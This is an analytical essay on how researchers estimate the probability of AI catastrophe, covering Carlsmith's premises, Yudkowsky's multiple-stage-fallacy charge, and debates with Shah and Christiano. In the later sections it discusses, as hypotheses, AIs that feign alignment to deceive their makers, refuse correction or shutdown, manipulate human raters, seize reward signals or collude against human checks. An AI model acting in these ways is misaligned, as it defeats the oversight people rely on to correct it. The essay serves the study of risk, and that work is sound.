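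This version gives a surprisingly high estimate. Carlsmith's six premises imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe once APS systems are feasible (5.1% divided by 65%), while Soares's three imply about 90% (77% divided by 85%). Anyone who gives the MIRI view as a whole a 10% chance of being right therefore gets 9% before counting any risk if that view is wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer of the report, made a similar argument from minimal deference to the pessimists. The same argument helps the optimists much less. Someone at 90% who gives a 10% chance to the view that there is no risk only drops to 81%.

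One weakness of the two-step version is that "right about stuff" covers several claims. Yudkowsky could be right that training doesn't reliably give an AI the intended goals but wrong about how suddenly a dangerous AI will appear. Someone who gives Yudkowsky's whole view 10% is estimating how likely its parts are to be true together, so the estimate again depends on conditional probabilities. The two-step version is still a useful check, because someone who gives 5% overall ought to be able to explain why the MIRI view deserves so little weight.

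Nuño Sempere, a skeptic from the forecasting group Samotsvety, wrote that when a short list such as Carlsmith's produces low estimates, either the method may be biased or AI risk may really be conjunctive. He was uneasy about drawing only the first conclusion and thought it principled to give some probability to each. On balance, he considered AI risk more conjunctive than disjunctive. He also felt social pressure in his circles to act as if everyone knew that Soares's reply had debunked such chains of reasoning.

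Sempere worried more about the concepts. A chain of steps can look sound and still fail because one of its terms doesn't quite fit the world, and he thought this danger was greater for forecasts 10 or 30 years out. He proposed adding steps to account for it. One of his suggested lists begins with the claim that "we are right about this AGI stuff", followed by whether AGI is dangerous and whether it leads to extinction. Another covers whether the concepts are good enough to support a chain of inferences, and what the risk is if they aren't. These steps apply Carlsmith's advice about shared causes to doubt about the whole field. They also include the term for other routes that Carlsmith had added only roughly. Sempere put the chance of feasible APS systems by 2070 at around 40% and the chance of doom at around 10%.

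### How much of the gap is about the world

On the three-premise version, Soares's total is 17 times Carlsmith's. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 on feasibility (85% against 65%), 2.7 on alignment (95% against 35%), and nearly 5 on disempowerment (95% against 20%). In their exchange, they give reasons for each difference.

On feasibility, Soares argued that experts used to name specific things AI couldn't do, such as recognizing images or playing Go, and that by 2021 they could no longer name many. Carlsmith found this plausible but worried that nobody understood AI well enough to recognize the remaining hurdles. He compared the situation to brain emulation, which may still be less than halfway to being achieved after decades of impressive neuroscience.

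The disagreement about alignment is largely about how people would behave. Soares expected the technical problem to be too hard to solve in the time between one team having a dangerous AI and somebody deploying one, though he didn't expect it to be the hardest problem humanity has faced. He imagined a team that finds its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrains it until the plans stop showing up, and carries on. Carlsmith thought a laboratory head would react much more strongly to such plans. He also expected researchers to learn about the real problem from years of work with sufficiently advanced systems, and gave some probability to alignment being easy, so that AIs more or less do what people train them to do.

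On the last premise, Soares thought that few AIs would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, so there might be no warning. He also didn't expect a warning to help. He said Covid had been a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he would bet that governments would not even ban risky virus research in response. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong public reaction against nuclear power after much smaller accidents. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centers. Soares agreed that a disaster like that might be enough, but thought an AI was very unlikely to be able to cause one without also being able to kill everyone.

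Some of the gap comes from method, and the exchange allows a rough estimate of how much. Carlsmith doubted that cases outside his premises carry as much as half of the total risk, so on his own view they could at most double his answer, from 5% to 10%. He was also thinking of revising premise 5, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage is more likely than he had assumed to be one where humanity loses control altogether. Raising that premise from 40% to 60%, for example, would multiply the total by 1.5. Together these corrections give about 15%, still only a fifth of Soares's 77%. The remaining difference must come from their views of the world or from a habit of choosing cautious numbers. Arithmetic can't separate the two, but the reasons they give make their views of the world look much more important. Carlsmith guessed that he was more optimistic about many things, so that he had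 real doubts about premises where Soares was above 90%, "and this adds up".

The other reviewers' numbers are further evidence that the six premises don't determine a particular answer. There were twelve reviewers, counting Soares and Lifland. The table compares four sets of numbers, including those of the philosopher David Thorstad, the most skeptical reviewer.

| Premise | Thorstad | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
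| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 75% | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 20% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 0.1% | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 0.5% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 98% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 0.00002% | 5% | 30% | 69% |

Soares's total is about three million times Thorstad's, although Thorstad thought APS systems more likely to be feasible than Carlsmith did. Readers with strong views can evidently express them through six stages. But the median of the twelve overall estimates is a little under 3%, not far from 1/64, so Soares may be right that the stages pull unsure people toward that figure. Kokotajlo allowed for this by giving an overall estimate of 65%, although his six numbers multiply to 44%.

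### The 80% premise in August 2025

Four years later, Yudkowsky returned to the report in an argument on LessWrong about moderates and radicals in AI safety. He asked how moderates at Open Philanthropy came to believe things that even others could now see were absurd. One of his examples was Carlsmith's 5%, which he called a "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate" that involved "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI".

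A commenter told Yudkowsky that this was false as stated. Carlsmith's 80% was the probability of strong incentives to build APS systems, given that they are feasible. That is a narrower claim, because an agent can plan without understanding what it would gain from power over people, and people may try to build something without a strong incentive. Yudkowsky accepted the correction "as to these simple facts" and said he had been posting from his phone.

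The commenter still agreed that the report suffers from the multiple-stage fallacy, but for a reason Yudkowsky hadn't given. Premise 2 isn't necessary, because an AI could take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. The commenter would have given the premise about 90%, perhaps 95%, because a different kind of AI might prove more competitive by the time APS systems were feasible. Another participant thought even that left too much doubt and offered to bet on it, suggesting that the premise count as true if people were spending over $1 billion a year on building such systems. The commenter had meant much more than $1 billion, and was surprised that the report barely explains what a strong incentive is.

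People who agreed about nearly everything could still assign the premise different probabilities because they read it differently. This illustrates the complaint that a statement short enough to be assigned a probability may be too vague for people to assign one reliably.

The premise also affects the total less than Yudkowsky's choice of it suggests. Raising only this premise from Carlsmith's 80% to 100% increases the total from 5.1% to 6.4%. His 40% figures for alignment difficulty and for humanity losing power lower the total much more, and events by 2025 hadn't settled either of them. Yudkowsky's main criticism was that moderates choose conclusions because they sound reasonable, and he took the report as an example. Some readers thought the error was worth learning from because it was obvious in hindsight. One replied that calling something obvious adds no evidence once the answer is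 known, and that people should show it is obvious beforehand. Soares, at least, had given the premise 100% in 2021.

### Five ways out

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published their case in a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and listed five things that might prevent doom. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

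| What might prevent doom | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes AI safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 30% |
| A frightening near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 40% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

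Doom needs all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He first put the last figure at 70%, which gives 2.3%, but raised it after learning that an advanced AI could probably run on a personal computer. He added a separate risk of about 8% that people would use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. He considered even 2.6% an insane risk to take and called for much more work on alignment.

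Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that this was the multiple-stage fallacy, which is infamous in MIRI circles. Bentham's Bulldog had expected the charge. He said that people can also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply, and that he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the failure of the others. He also argued that his case differed from Silver's, because Trump would very likely get through the remaining stages if he got through three, whereas better methods might still align an AI that ordinary training had left misaligned.

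Harms answered that saying "this is conditional" doesn't make it so. He objected to Bentham's Bulldog's remark that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. The outside view means judging a case by what usually happens in similar cases, without going into its details. To show the problem with doing this at every step, Harms imagined estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Someone who knows nothing about a particular year, such as 2093, might put the chance of surviving it at 99%. But 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 37%, so these cautious-sounding estimates would lead that person to conclude that superintelligence has a 63% chance of killing everyone.

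Soares's formula also fits the five-stage estimate better than it fitted Carlsmith's. Five steps at 50% each would give 3.1%, close to the 2.6% that Bentham's Bulldog reached. But his individual numbers range from 30% to 90%, and he argues for each, so the resemblance is only a reason to look more closely at the stages.

Harms did look at them, and his best criticism is about the two stages on alignment. In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI to give the responses people prefer, makes AI safe by default. In the third, better methods succeed after RLHF has failed. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for hope in the third stage include steering the AI's drives with reinforcement learning and training it in many different environments, but that stage assumes that this sort of training didn't work. Harms calls this double counting and suggests merging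 the stages into one with a 91% chance of success.

Merging the two stages doesn't change the total by itself, since the two 70% figures already imply 91% (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). The total changes only if the failure of ordinary training makes the better methods less likely to work. If their chance of success fell from 70% to 30%, for example, the risk of doom would rise from 2.6% to 6%. Harms later conceded that Bentham's Bulldog had probably used RLHF as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods in general, and that much of his own criticism of the second stage might therefore fail. But that broader meaning makes the double counting worse, because it leaves fewer methods that could succeed in the third stage.

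Harms's treatment of the near miss is odder, because it applies the method he is criticizing to a reason for hope. He writes that for a near miss to save humanity, the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes Bentham's Bulldog's remark that five steps at 80% each have only about a one in three chance of all happening, and concludes that 60% is far too high. This fairly applies Soares's advice to look for the "ands" on the other side, but it is open to the same objections. If an AI attack were terrible enough for everyone to notice, governments would also be more likely to act together, so the later steps should get more than 80%. Even if Harms's one in three is right, using it instead of 60% raises the risk of doom only to 4.4%.

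He also names ways to reach doom that the stages leave out. Most AIs might be well aligned while a single rogue one holds humanity hostage with a weapon. People might gradually lose power in competition with AIs, without any attack. Human misuse is another, though Bentham's Bulldog had counted that separately. These possibilities make 2.6% too low as a total, but Harms doesn't put numbers on them, so it's unclear by how much.

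Harms proposes two stages in place of the five. People might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning, and if they do build it, things might still turn out fine. This division fits the book better, because the title is a conditional claim and Yudkowsky and Soares don't say that anyone is bound to build superintelligence. A ban after a near miss would not be evidence against them, and they would welcome one. If the first and fourth stages are counted under "might not build it", Bentham's Bulldog's other numbers give a risk of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 7%, if people build superintelligence and don't stop. That is above the 5% below which Harms calls anyone overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog is still very far from Yudkowsky and Soares, mainly because he gives a 91% chance that one alignment method or another will work. Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog has far too much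 faith in RLHF, and calls this the disagreement they are least likely to resolve.

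## Yudkowsky's dialogue with Rohin Shah on consistent stories

Accusing other people of the multiple-stage fallacy doesn't explain why anyone should expect doom. In a long text conversation in November 2021 with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, Yudkowsky gave a positive reason for judging the case as a whole. He argued that hopeful pictures of AI look plausible only while people consider their parts separately.

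In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that world-changing plans require an AI that thinks about consequences and works around obstacles, that people will build such an AI, and that this is a major reason for fear. But Shah saw a real chance that the AI's goals would be good enough without much effort, and that imperfect safety measures would hold until AI could help end the danger.

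The log begins with Shah's summary of an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and another researcher, Richard Ngo. Shah had called one line of reasoning Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people to stop doing this, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasized other things if asked other questions. Shah then asked whether the argument was one of several fairly independent reasons for Yudkowsky's view, so that losing it would make almost no difference, or the main one, so that refuting it would make a big difference. Yudkowsky didn't pick either in the conversation.

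### An assistant that is both powerful and safe

Yudkowsky complained that optimists describe AI too abstractly. His example was "an AGI that just helps humans instead of replacing them". When asked how powerful this AI is, the optimist can imagine it handing people complete recipes for protein factories that build nanotechnology, and when asked how safe it is, can imagine it giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem. Both answers may be right, but they are about different AIs. If the optimist wrote down what the AI actually does, its power and its danger would both be visible. Megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms are obviously powerful, and no human could check what they are all for.

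He then asked Shah what it would look like for a safely narrow AI to help with alignment research. Shah suggested that an AI could inspect a neural network and give its parts names that people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make the network do something people would rate as bad. Developers could then use those inputs for further training or as a test. Shah thought an AI could know a lot about how a network's activity relates to human concepts without being a general planner.

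Yudkowsky replied that "AIs helping us with alignment" could mean three things:

- The AI is brilliant enough to hand over a textbook from the future that makes building a safe superintelligence easy. This would be enough, but such an AI would itself kill people.
- The AI helps with literature reviews. This is safe, but too weak to matter. If it were enough to save the world, he said, people should already be trying to spend at least $50 million on it.
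- Researchers use clever training methods to translate parts of a network into human language. This had always been the plan, and he didn't expect it to be enough.

Shah said he meant the last of these and agreed that separating them was good. Yudkowsky had already said he expected it to fail because better tools for reading networks would give people stronger evidence that their AI was planning to kill them, but no way to make it stop. Shah had answered that training on the bad inputs was a way to change the AI, though he expected Yudkowsky to dismiss this as another trick.

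Yudkowsky's demand for detail made Shah choose one AI, as Yudkowsky wanted. But the AI he chose wasn't contradictory, since an assistant that names parts of a network might well be safe. They disagreed about whether it would help enough, and Shah thought this was because they differed on how hard alignment would be. Nate Soares, who was also in the conversation, wasn't convinced that Shah understood which problems worried Yudkowsky. He later asked Shah to explain, as someone at MIRI would, why it is hard to point an AI at the right goal. Soares called the answer passable, so it is less likely that they disagreed simply because Shah misunderstood Yudkowsky.

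### Gold, steel and flesh

Yudkowsky stated the general principle a week later, after arguing with Shah about a training method called debate, in which two copies of an AI defend different answers and a human judge rewards the better one. Shah proposed starting with easy questions, such as proving theorems, and working up to the question of how to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky didn't believe that an AI trained only on text would get that far. Language models have since made original discoveries by reasoning in text, so he was probably wrong, though he had allowed that models with a somewhat different architecture might succeed.

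Shah asked him to assume that it did get that far and that its training carried over correctly to new situations, and then to say what would go wrong. Yudkowsky wanted to know what was inside the AI. To predict what scientists write, he argued, it would have to do something like science. Humans do science by inventing explanations, noticing where they fail and adjusting them, all with the goal of making better predictions. If nobody specifies how the AI does this, people can think of it as powerful at one moment and harmless at the next. Shah concluded that Yudkowsky thought the assumption removed the entire problem, and Yudkowsky agreed.

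Yudkowsky compared the optimists to alchemists who hope for a single material with the shine of gold, the hardness of steel and the ability of flesh to heal itself. They can hope for any combination as long as they don't know what makes steel hard or lets flesh heal. He allowed that someone might eventually make such a material, but not without understanding its internal structure, and not within two years. He said the critical insight is that any consistent, reasonable story about underlying mechanisms will produce "less optimistic forecasts than the ones you get by freely combining surface desiderata". Surface desiderata are properties that people want and can describe without knowing what would produce them.

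Shah replied that he didn't understand why this would be true of *any* consistent story. In March 2022, when the participants answered questions on LessWrong in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, he said that he accepted the principle but thought it very weak. Someone who freely combined all the most hopeful properties would put the chance of doom at about zero. The principle implies that the real chance is higher than that, but Shah's own estimate was already higher, and the principle gives no reason to raise it to near-certainty. He also said that he wasn't combining properties freely, but predicting what an AI would be like from what its training rewards.

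A commenter called Vaniver, who was sympathetic to Yudkowsky, answered that even one loose assumption might let someone believe in a 5% chance of doom when the true chance is 100%. Vaniver had once made this kind of mistake with Arrow's theorem, which says that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Vaniver didn't believe the theorem until they tried to write out a complete voting rule that met the conditions and found that they couldn't. The example shows that this mistake is possible and that writing out the details can reveal it. But Arrow proved that his conditions conflict, and nobody has a similar proof about AI.

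The closest passage in Shah and Yudkowsky is about corrigibility, Yudkowsky's term for whatever would keep an AI built slightly wrong from resisting correction or shutdown. Shah brought up cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a design in which the AI doesn't know what people want and tries to find out. While it is unsure, it asks questions and avoids irreversible actions. Yudkowsky pointed out that this caution lasts only as long as the uncertainty. Once the AI has learned enough, it stops taking corrections. If its starting assumptions were wrong, it will then be pursuing the wrong thing and won't let anyone switch it off.

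Shah agreed that such an AI wouldn't let people shut it down. His point, which the others accepted, was only that an AI can consistently aim to learn what is good. Soares said that MIRI had once hoped to show that the tension between corrigibility and pursuing goals effectively was superficial, but had failed. MIRI's failed attempts to combine these two desirable properties are evidence that they may conflict, but not proof, because a design that MIRI didn't find may exist.

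### One worked-out story or many

In his closing comment on the conversations, Ngo proposed that people stop debating Yudkowsky's worldview and try to inhabit it deeply enough to rederive his conclusions. Vaniver took this up in the LessWrong discussion, saying that Yudkowsky seemed to have one coherent picture of the world, while others often made statements that were "not absurd" but weren't on their mainline. A mainline is the detailed, consistent story of the future that a person treats as their leading hypothesis. Vaniver took it to be the story with more weight than any other, though that weight can be well under 50%, and suggested that it might be like a startup's plan, which has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written.

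John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, defended the idea by comparing it to building a mathematical model. Before deriving anything from a set of conditions that a system should satisfy, it helps to check that they can all hold at once. A quick way is to find one example that satisfies them all, which also shows which features the conditions fix and which they leave open. Similarly, a detailed story about the future can show whether several things that each tend to happen could happen together.

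Soares used a simpler illustration. Someone who thinks about evenness and oddness instead of picturing particular numbers might lose track of how the two are related and claim to be able to picture a number that is both. Pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't support the claim. The person has to produce one number that is both, and will fail. Soares thought almost nobody visibly tried to do the equivalent for hopeful futures with AGI, and he asked Shah to describe one in great detail.

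Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had debated Yudkowsky in the same series, answered that he has a broad distribution over possible worlds. He imagines several futures at random and starts again with new ones if he notices an inconsistency. He didn't think "mainline" described this well except in unusual cases, and he found that neat stories that fit everything usually don't work well unless someone makes them up in hindsight.

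Shah gave much the same answer. When he says "maybe X happens", he means that he gives real probability to futures containing X, so the remark does come from his complete view of the world. He would have a mainline about whether rain will make the sidewalk wet, but he saw no reason to always have one about something as complicated as the future. An ideal reasoner, he argued, keeps many hypotheses and moves probability between them as evidence comes in. Another participant added that someone who sees ten very different futures, each about 10% likely, would have to make some arbitrary choices to name one as the mainline.

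This disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Shah said that Wentworth's technique was very useful and objected mainly to calling it a mainline. He thought that, by Vaniver's definition, he had been describing his own mainline at some points in the dialogue, and one of his top ten stories whenever he talked about possible worlds. Checking for consistency is a good reason to work stories out in detail, but it works equally well for one story or ten and doesn't favor the pessimists' story over the others. A consistent story shows that its ending is possible, but to become nearly certain of doom, a person still has to consider all the stories that end differently.

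Christiano suspected that the real difference was Yudkowsky's belief in strong regularities that hold across all these futures. When someone describes a hopeful future, Yudkowsky picks out the feature that breaks one of the regularities and finds it improbable. The other person sees that feature as one more detail in a story whose details are each unlikely anyway. If so, asking everyone for a mainline won't help much, and they would do better to argue about the regularity. Ngo also warned against reading too much into Vaniver's impression, because other people's thinking will look piecemeal both to someone who knows more than they do and to someone who is overconfident.

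In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Soares again asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for a story "full of implausibly concrete details" in which things go well. Shah linked to a document he had written a couple of years earlier, mostly about the period before AI could kill everyone. A reader objected that working interpretability tools would reveal the AI's plan to kill people without showing how to fix the AI, so the story still needed a miracle. Shah agreed that his document didn't deal with this. The criticism of that story was fair, and Yudkowsky had made the same objection to the assistant that names parts of a network.

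### Two hopes at 60%

Suppose someone hopes that AI assistants will be capable enough to make a decisive difference to alignment research and that they will be safe to use, and gives each hope a probability of 0.6. The chance that both come true depends on how the hopes are related.

| How the hopes are related | Chance that the assistants are safe, given that they are capable | Chance of both |
| --- | --- | --- |
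| They conflict as much as possible | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| They are independent | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Each is true exactly when the other is | 1 | 0.6 |

The chance of both can't be less than 0.2, because the two probabilities add up to 1.2 and any excess over 1 must be overlap. It can't be more than 0.6, because both hopes can't come true more often than either one does. Someone who assumes independence and answers 0.36 will be too optimistic if the hopes conflict and too pessimistic if they support each other. The limits also give no reason to lean toward pessimism, because when two hopes are equally likely, the possible range always extends at least as far above the independent figure as below it (here 0.24 against 0.16).

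Yudkowsky would probably reject the starting figures. If no AI can be both capable enough and safe, the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so they can't both be 0.6. On his view, the person went wrong before multiplying, by imagining an AI that designs nanotechnology when judging capability and one that gives hints when judging safety. To correct this, the person has to describe a capable assistant and then estimate the conditional probability that the same assistant is safe. The correlated premises in Carlsmith's estimate also need conditional probabilities. The argument about surface desiderata is therefore a good reason to divide the case carefully, but not to avoid dividing it.

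It becomes more serious as the number of properties grows. With three hopes at 0.6 each, the probability that all three come true is about 0.22 if they are independent. The upper limit is still 0.6, but the lower limit falls to zero. Each hope can be likely, and each pair possible, even if all three never happen together. The alchemist might be able to make something shiny and hard, something hard and self-healing, and something shiny and self-healing, but nothing that is all three.

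Shah and Vaniver argued about whether multiplying probabilities usually gives an answer that is too high or too low. Vaniver noted that a random whole number has a 50% chance of being even and a 50% chance of being odd. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of being both, when the right answer is zero. Vaniver couldn't easily think of a similar example in which multiplying gives too low an answer. Shah offered the chance that a number is both even and divisible by 4. Multiplying 1/2 by 1/4 gives 12.5%, but the right answer is 25%, because every number divisible by 4 is even.

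Vaniver gave a real example, an analysis of cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells in large tanks called bioreactors. Forecasts assumed that bioreactors would improve on many measures at once, but some of those measures improve as the tank gets bigger and others as it gets smaller. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, an AI that learned to play the team video game Dota 2. Winning seemed to require long-range planning, teamwork, an understanding of cause and effect, and ways of coping with hidden information and a huge number of possible moves. People thought it very unlikely that one algorithm would have all of these, but a fairly standard training method with a few adjustments was enough. Shah concluded that the direction of the error depends on whether the features help or hinder each other, and he didn't expect to be able to predict it.

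In the comment about cultured meat, Vaniver also argued that adding a condition can never make it more likely that a solution exists. This is true, but it only means that the chance of meeting every condition can't exceed the chance of meeting the hardest one. The independent figure is already within that limit.

Vaniver made a stronger point when he said that people are usually searching for a solution. Someone who considers many plans and keeps the one that looks best will tend to choose a plan that looks better than it is. Shah agreed that searching can produce a systematic error. For example, ten alignment plans might all depend on the same feature of the world, which has a 10% chance of being real. Treating the plans as independent gives a 65% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but the true chance is at most 10%. Shah said he didn't reason like this. Vaniver thought that Yudkowsky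 suspects nearly everyone of some bias like this toward optimism, but nobody in the discussion had data on how common it is among alignment researchers.

The same mistake can make doom look too likely. In Lifland's case of many developers, a 10% risk from each of ten developers gives a total risk of 65% only if the risks are independent. If all ten use the same training method, and it is either safe for everyone or dangerous for everyone, the total risk stays at 10%.

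### Do the parts of a doom story fit together?

Shah told Yudkowsky that stories of doom lacked concrete detail too. He didn't object to the part where a hostile superintelligence designs a deadly pathogen, but he thought the stories left out how people built the superintelligence and why its goals were bad enough to cause extinction.

Yudkowsky offered a story about a larger version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games. Its developers train it on every video game, text, images, computer puzzles and tasks with robots. It gets better at planning and learns a lot about the people who write the text. Eventually it works out that people affect some of its tasks, and it starts trying to manipulate those people. The developers notice this warning sign but can only hide it, not remove its cause, while AGI keeps getting easier for others to build.

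Shah could follow this, though he wasn't sure it would happen so quickly. But when he asked what goal the AI would be pursuing, Yudkowsky said it would be very hard to guess. Someone who knew only that evolution selects for leaving descendants would have had little chance of predicting what humans want. Yudkowsky offered to make up some "weird false specifics", and Shah thought they probably wouldn't change his mind. Shah also accepted that people can be in danger without having a good concrete story about it. That seems right, but it should apply to both sides. If a doom story can leave out the AI's goal, the lack of a complete hopeful story isn't strong evidence that there is no hope.

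The doom story also requires that the AI's ability to plan carries over from training to new and much more dangerous situations while its corrigibility doesn't. These two properties may not fit together well. Shah said that nobody would accept the argument that a robot trained to drive only blue cars is sure to drive red cars badly. Yudkowsky agreed that a new situation doesn't guarantee failure, since humans evolved on the savannah and can work in space. But he expected the planning to carry over and the corrigibility not to.

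Soares explained the difference by saying that nearly every task an AI trains on rewards general problem-solving, whereas human values are much further removed from the training and have no simple boundary. Shah answered that text on the internet contains a lot about human values, and that training on human feedback is fairly close to training on them. If Shah is right, an AI that carries its abilities over well is also more likely to carry over the values, so each half of the doom story makes the other less likely. That doesn't follow if Soares is right. Here too, someone who gives each half a probability of 0.6 could give both together a probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.

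Shah also complained that the argument often seemed circular. When he asked why an AI would have bad goals, people told him that a capable AI with bad goals would kill everyone in its way. Yudkowsky didn't want to leave this unanswered, so he later gave two reasons an AI would have bad goals. First, training an AI toward a goal tends to produce other goals that happened to match it during training. Evolution, for instance, produced humans who build Moon rockets without caring much about how many descendants they leave. Second, human raters make systematic mistakes. An AI that learned exactly what they reward would learn those mistakes too, and would do best by manipulating the raters or taking control of the reward signal.

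These two reasons can't describe the same AI, because in one the AI fails to learn what the raters reward and in the other it learns this perfectly. They are consistent if Yudkowsky means them as answers to two different cases. A person could also accept or reject each one separately, so Yudkowsky did divide his case when Shah pressed him. Shah had already suggested that AIs could help raters catch their mistakes, which again raises the question of whether an assistant can be both useful enough and safe.

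Yudkowsky also argued that surprises about powerful technologies are mostly bad. When engineers are wrong about a rocket, it explodes, because the forces in it are large compared with what its materials can stand. They don't find that the steel was stronger than they thought and the rocket came back with fewer scratches than expected. A good forecaster should therefore be pessimistic enough to be pleasantly surprised about half the time. Unlike the general point about consistency, this argument implies a direction for the error, but only if building AGI is like building rockets. Soares suggested that optimists might answer that many things work out easily and people hardly notice them.

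Shah could usually agree that people would have to solve a given problem to *guarantee* safety, but he couldn't see why leaving it unsolved would make death nearly certain. He mentioned an uncharitable explanation, that Yudkowsky and Soares had a "Murphy bias" and assumed the worst wherever they lacked an ironclad argument for safety, but he didn't think it was true. He thought the crux might instead be the first critical try. He agreed that people would die if they failed to align the first superintelligence they couldn't control, but he mostly rejected the further claim that working with weaker, controllable AIs would teach them almost nothing about that situation. Yudkowsky replied that early failures do teach something. For example, the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in the 1950s hoped to make great progress on AI in one summer, and they learned from their failure that the problem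 was harder than they had thought, but not how to build AGI.

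## The 2022 list graded item by item, and the claim that ruin has many routes

Shah accepted many of Yudkowsky's points without seeing why they made death nearly certain. In the summer of 2022, other researchers went through the 2022 list item by item, and most of them reached a similar view. Paul Christiano was the first to do so in detail, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which he posted two weeks after *AGI Ruin*. It lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and he says he mostly states the disagreements without arguing for them.

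Christiano agrees with much of what alarms people about the list. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, possibly in a sudden coup. He also thinks people may not agree about the danger until it has arrived. If very powerful unaligned AIs were already running on a server farm, he would give humanity very little chance of keeping control. He doesn't think any current alignment plan is especially likely to work without a lot of revision. In 2019 he was 50-50 on whether people would rise to the challenge, and the response to Covid lowered his confidence.

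Yet his estimate of the risk is far below Yudkowsky's. In a comment, he said the chance of losing control of the future in this way was closer to 20% than to 99.99%, and that extinction was a bit less likely. He later gave a range of 10 to 20%.

### What Christiano rejects

Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He says Yudkowsky often shifts from this to the different claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He argues that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures to work on and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. He worries that nothing will force developers to do this work before they build AGI, which he thinks makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

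Christiano makes a related point about item 13, where Yudkowsky argues that many problems won't appear until an AI is dangerous. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that learns to look aligned in order to deceive its makers. Christiano replies that people can study this kind of deception in advance. They die if they fail to solve it, but otherwise they can go on to study the problems it was hiding. Someone who counts the hidden problems as a separate risk is therefore counting some of the same failures twice.

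Christiano also thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. Aligned AIs could lower the risk by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise take to grow. None of these has to be decisive alone. He expects AIs to become useful for such work well before they can overpower people. He also expects people to be able to check the work, because in nearly every field checking a result is much easier than producing it.

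Some of Christiano's objections are about logic. Yudkowsky often finds a flaw in one version of a research project, such as using interpretability tools (tools for seeing what happens inside a neural network) during training. But the project succeeds if *any* version works, and future researchers will get to choose the details. Christiano notes that Yudkowsky expects AIs to find some way of causing trouble even if nobody can say which, but doesn't reason the same way about future researchers.

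Item 35 is about schemes in which AIs check one another. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs would act together against people. Christiano answers that developers don't have to rely on the AIs' incentives, because they can keep training until they find an AI that raises convincing objections to other AIs' proposals. To dismiss this, Yudkowsky needs to claim both that AIs will cooperate and that the checkable activities developers can train for won't work as checks. His position fails if either claim is false, and Christiano thinks he obscures this by switching between them, though Christiano says he may be misreading the item. So an item that looks like one more route to doom can itself require several claims to be true. If a reader gives the first claim here 80%, and the second 80% given the first, the probability that both are true is 64%.

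Overall, Christiano thinks Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but asserts far more than his arguments support. He also thinks the list doesn't address the most serious hopes for alignment. He says that may not have been its purpose, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the list to estimate the probability of doom. Richard Ngo agreed in the comments. Yudkowsky had told him many times during their debate how hard these ideas were to explain, and Ngo thought that someone who understood them well enough to justify such confidence would have found them easier to explain. That difficulty is rather weak evidence against Yudkowsky's confidence, since Ngo also grants that some of Yudkowsky's earlier listeners were very bad at understanding him.

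### Yudkowsky's replies

In 2022 Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, which had published a report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. He wrote that the report describes at least ten difficulties as severe as the roughly twenty technical ones in *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky skimmed the report and couldn't find them collected anywhere. He said that people should collect the problems they are trying to solve in one place for others to look over, and that he hadn't done enough of this himself. Christiano pointed him to a long footnote in the post, but doubted that a bulleted list would have improved the report, which works through possible solutions to one central problem and what goes wrong with each.

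The two made more progress on item 32, in which Yudkowsky argues that an AI trained to imitate human text can only become powerful enough if it develops a non-imitative intelligence inside. Christiano thought there might be roughly a 50-50 chance that imitating human thought would be competitive by the time AI transforms the world. Yudkowsky replied that imitation can certainly produce powerful systems, but that in the limit it produces an AI with its own aims that has figured out how to imitate people.

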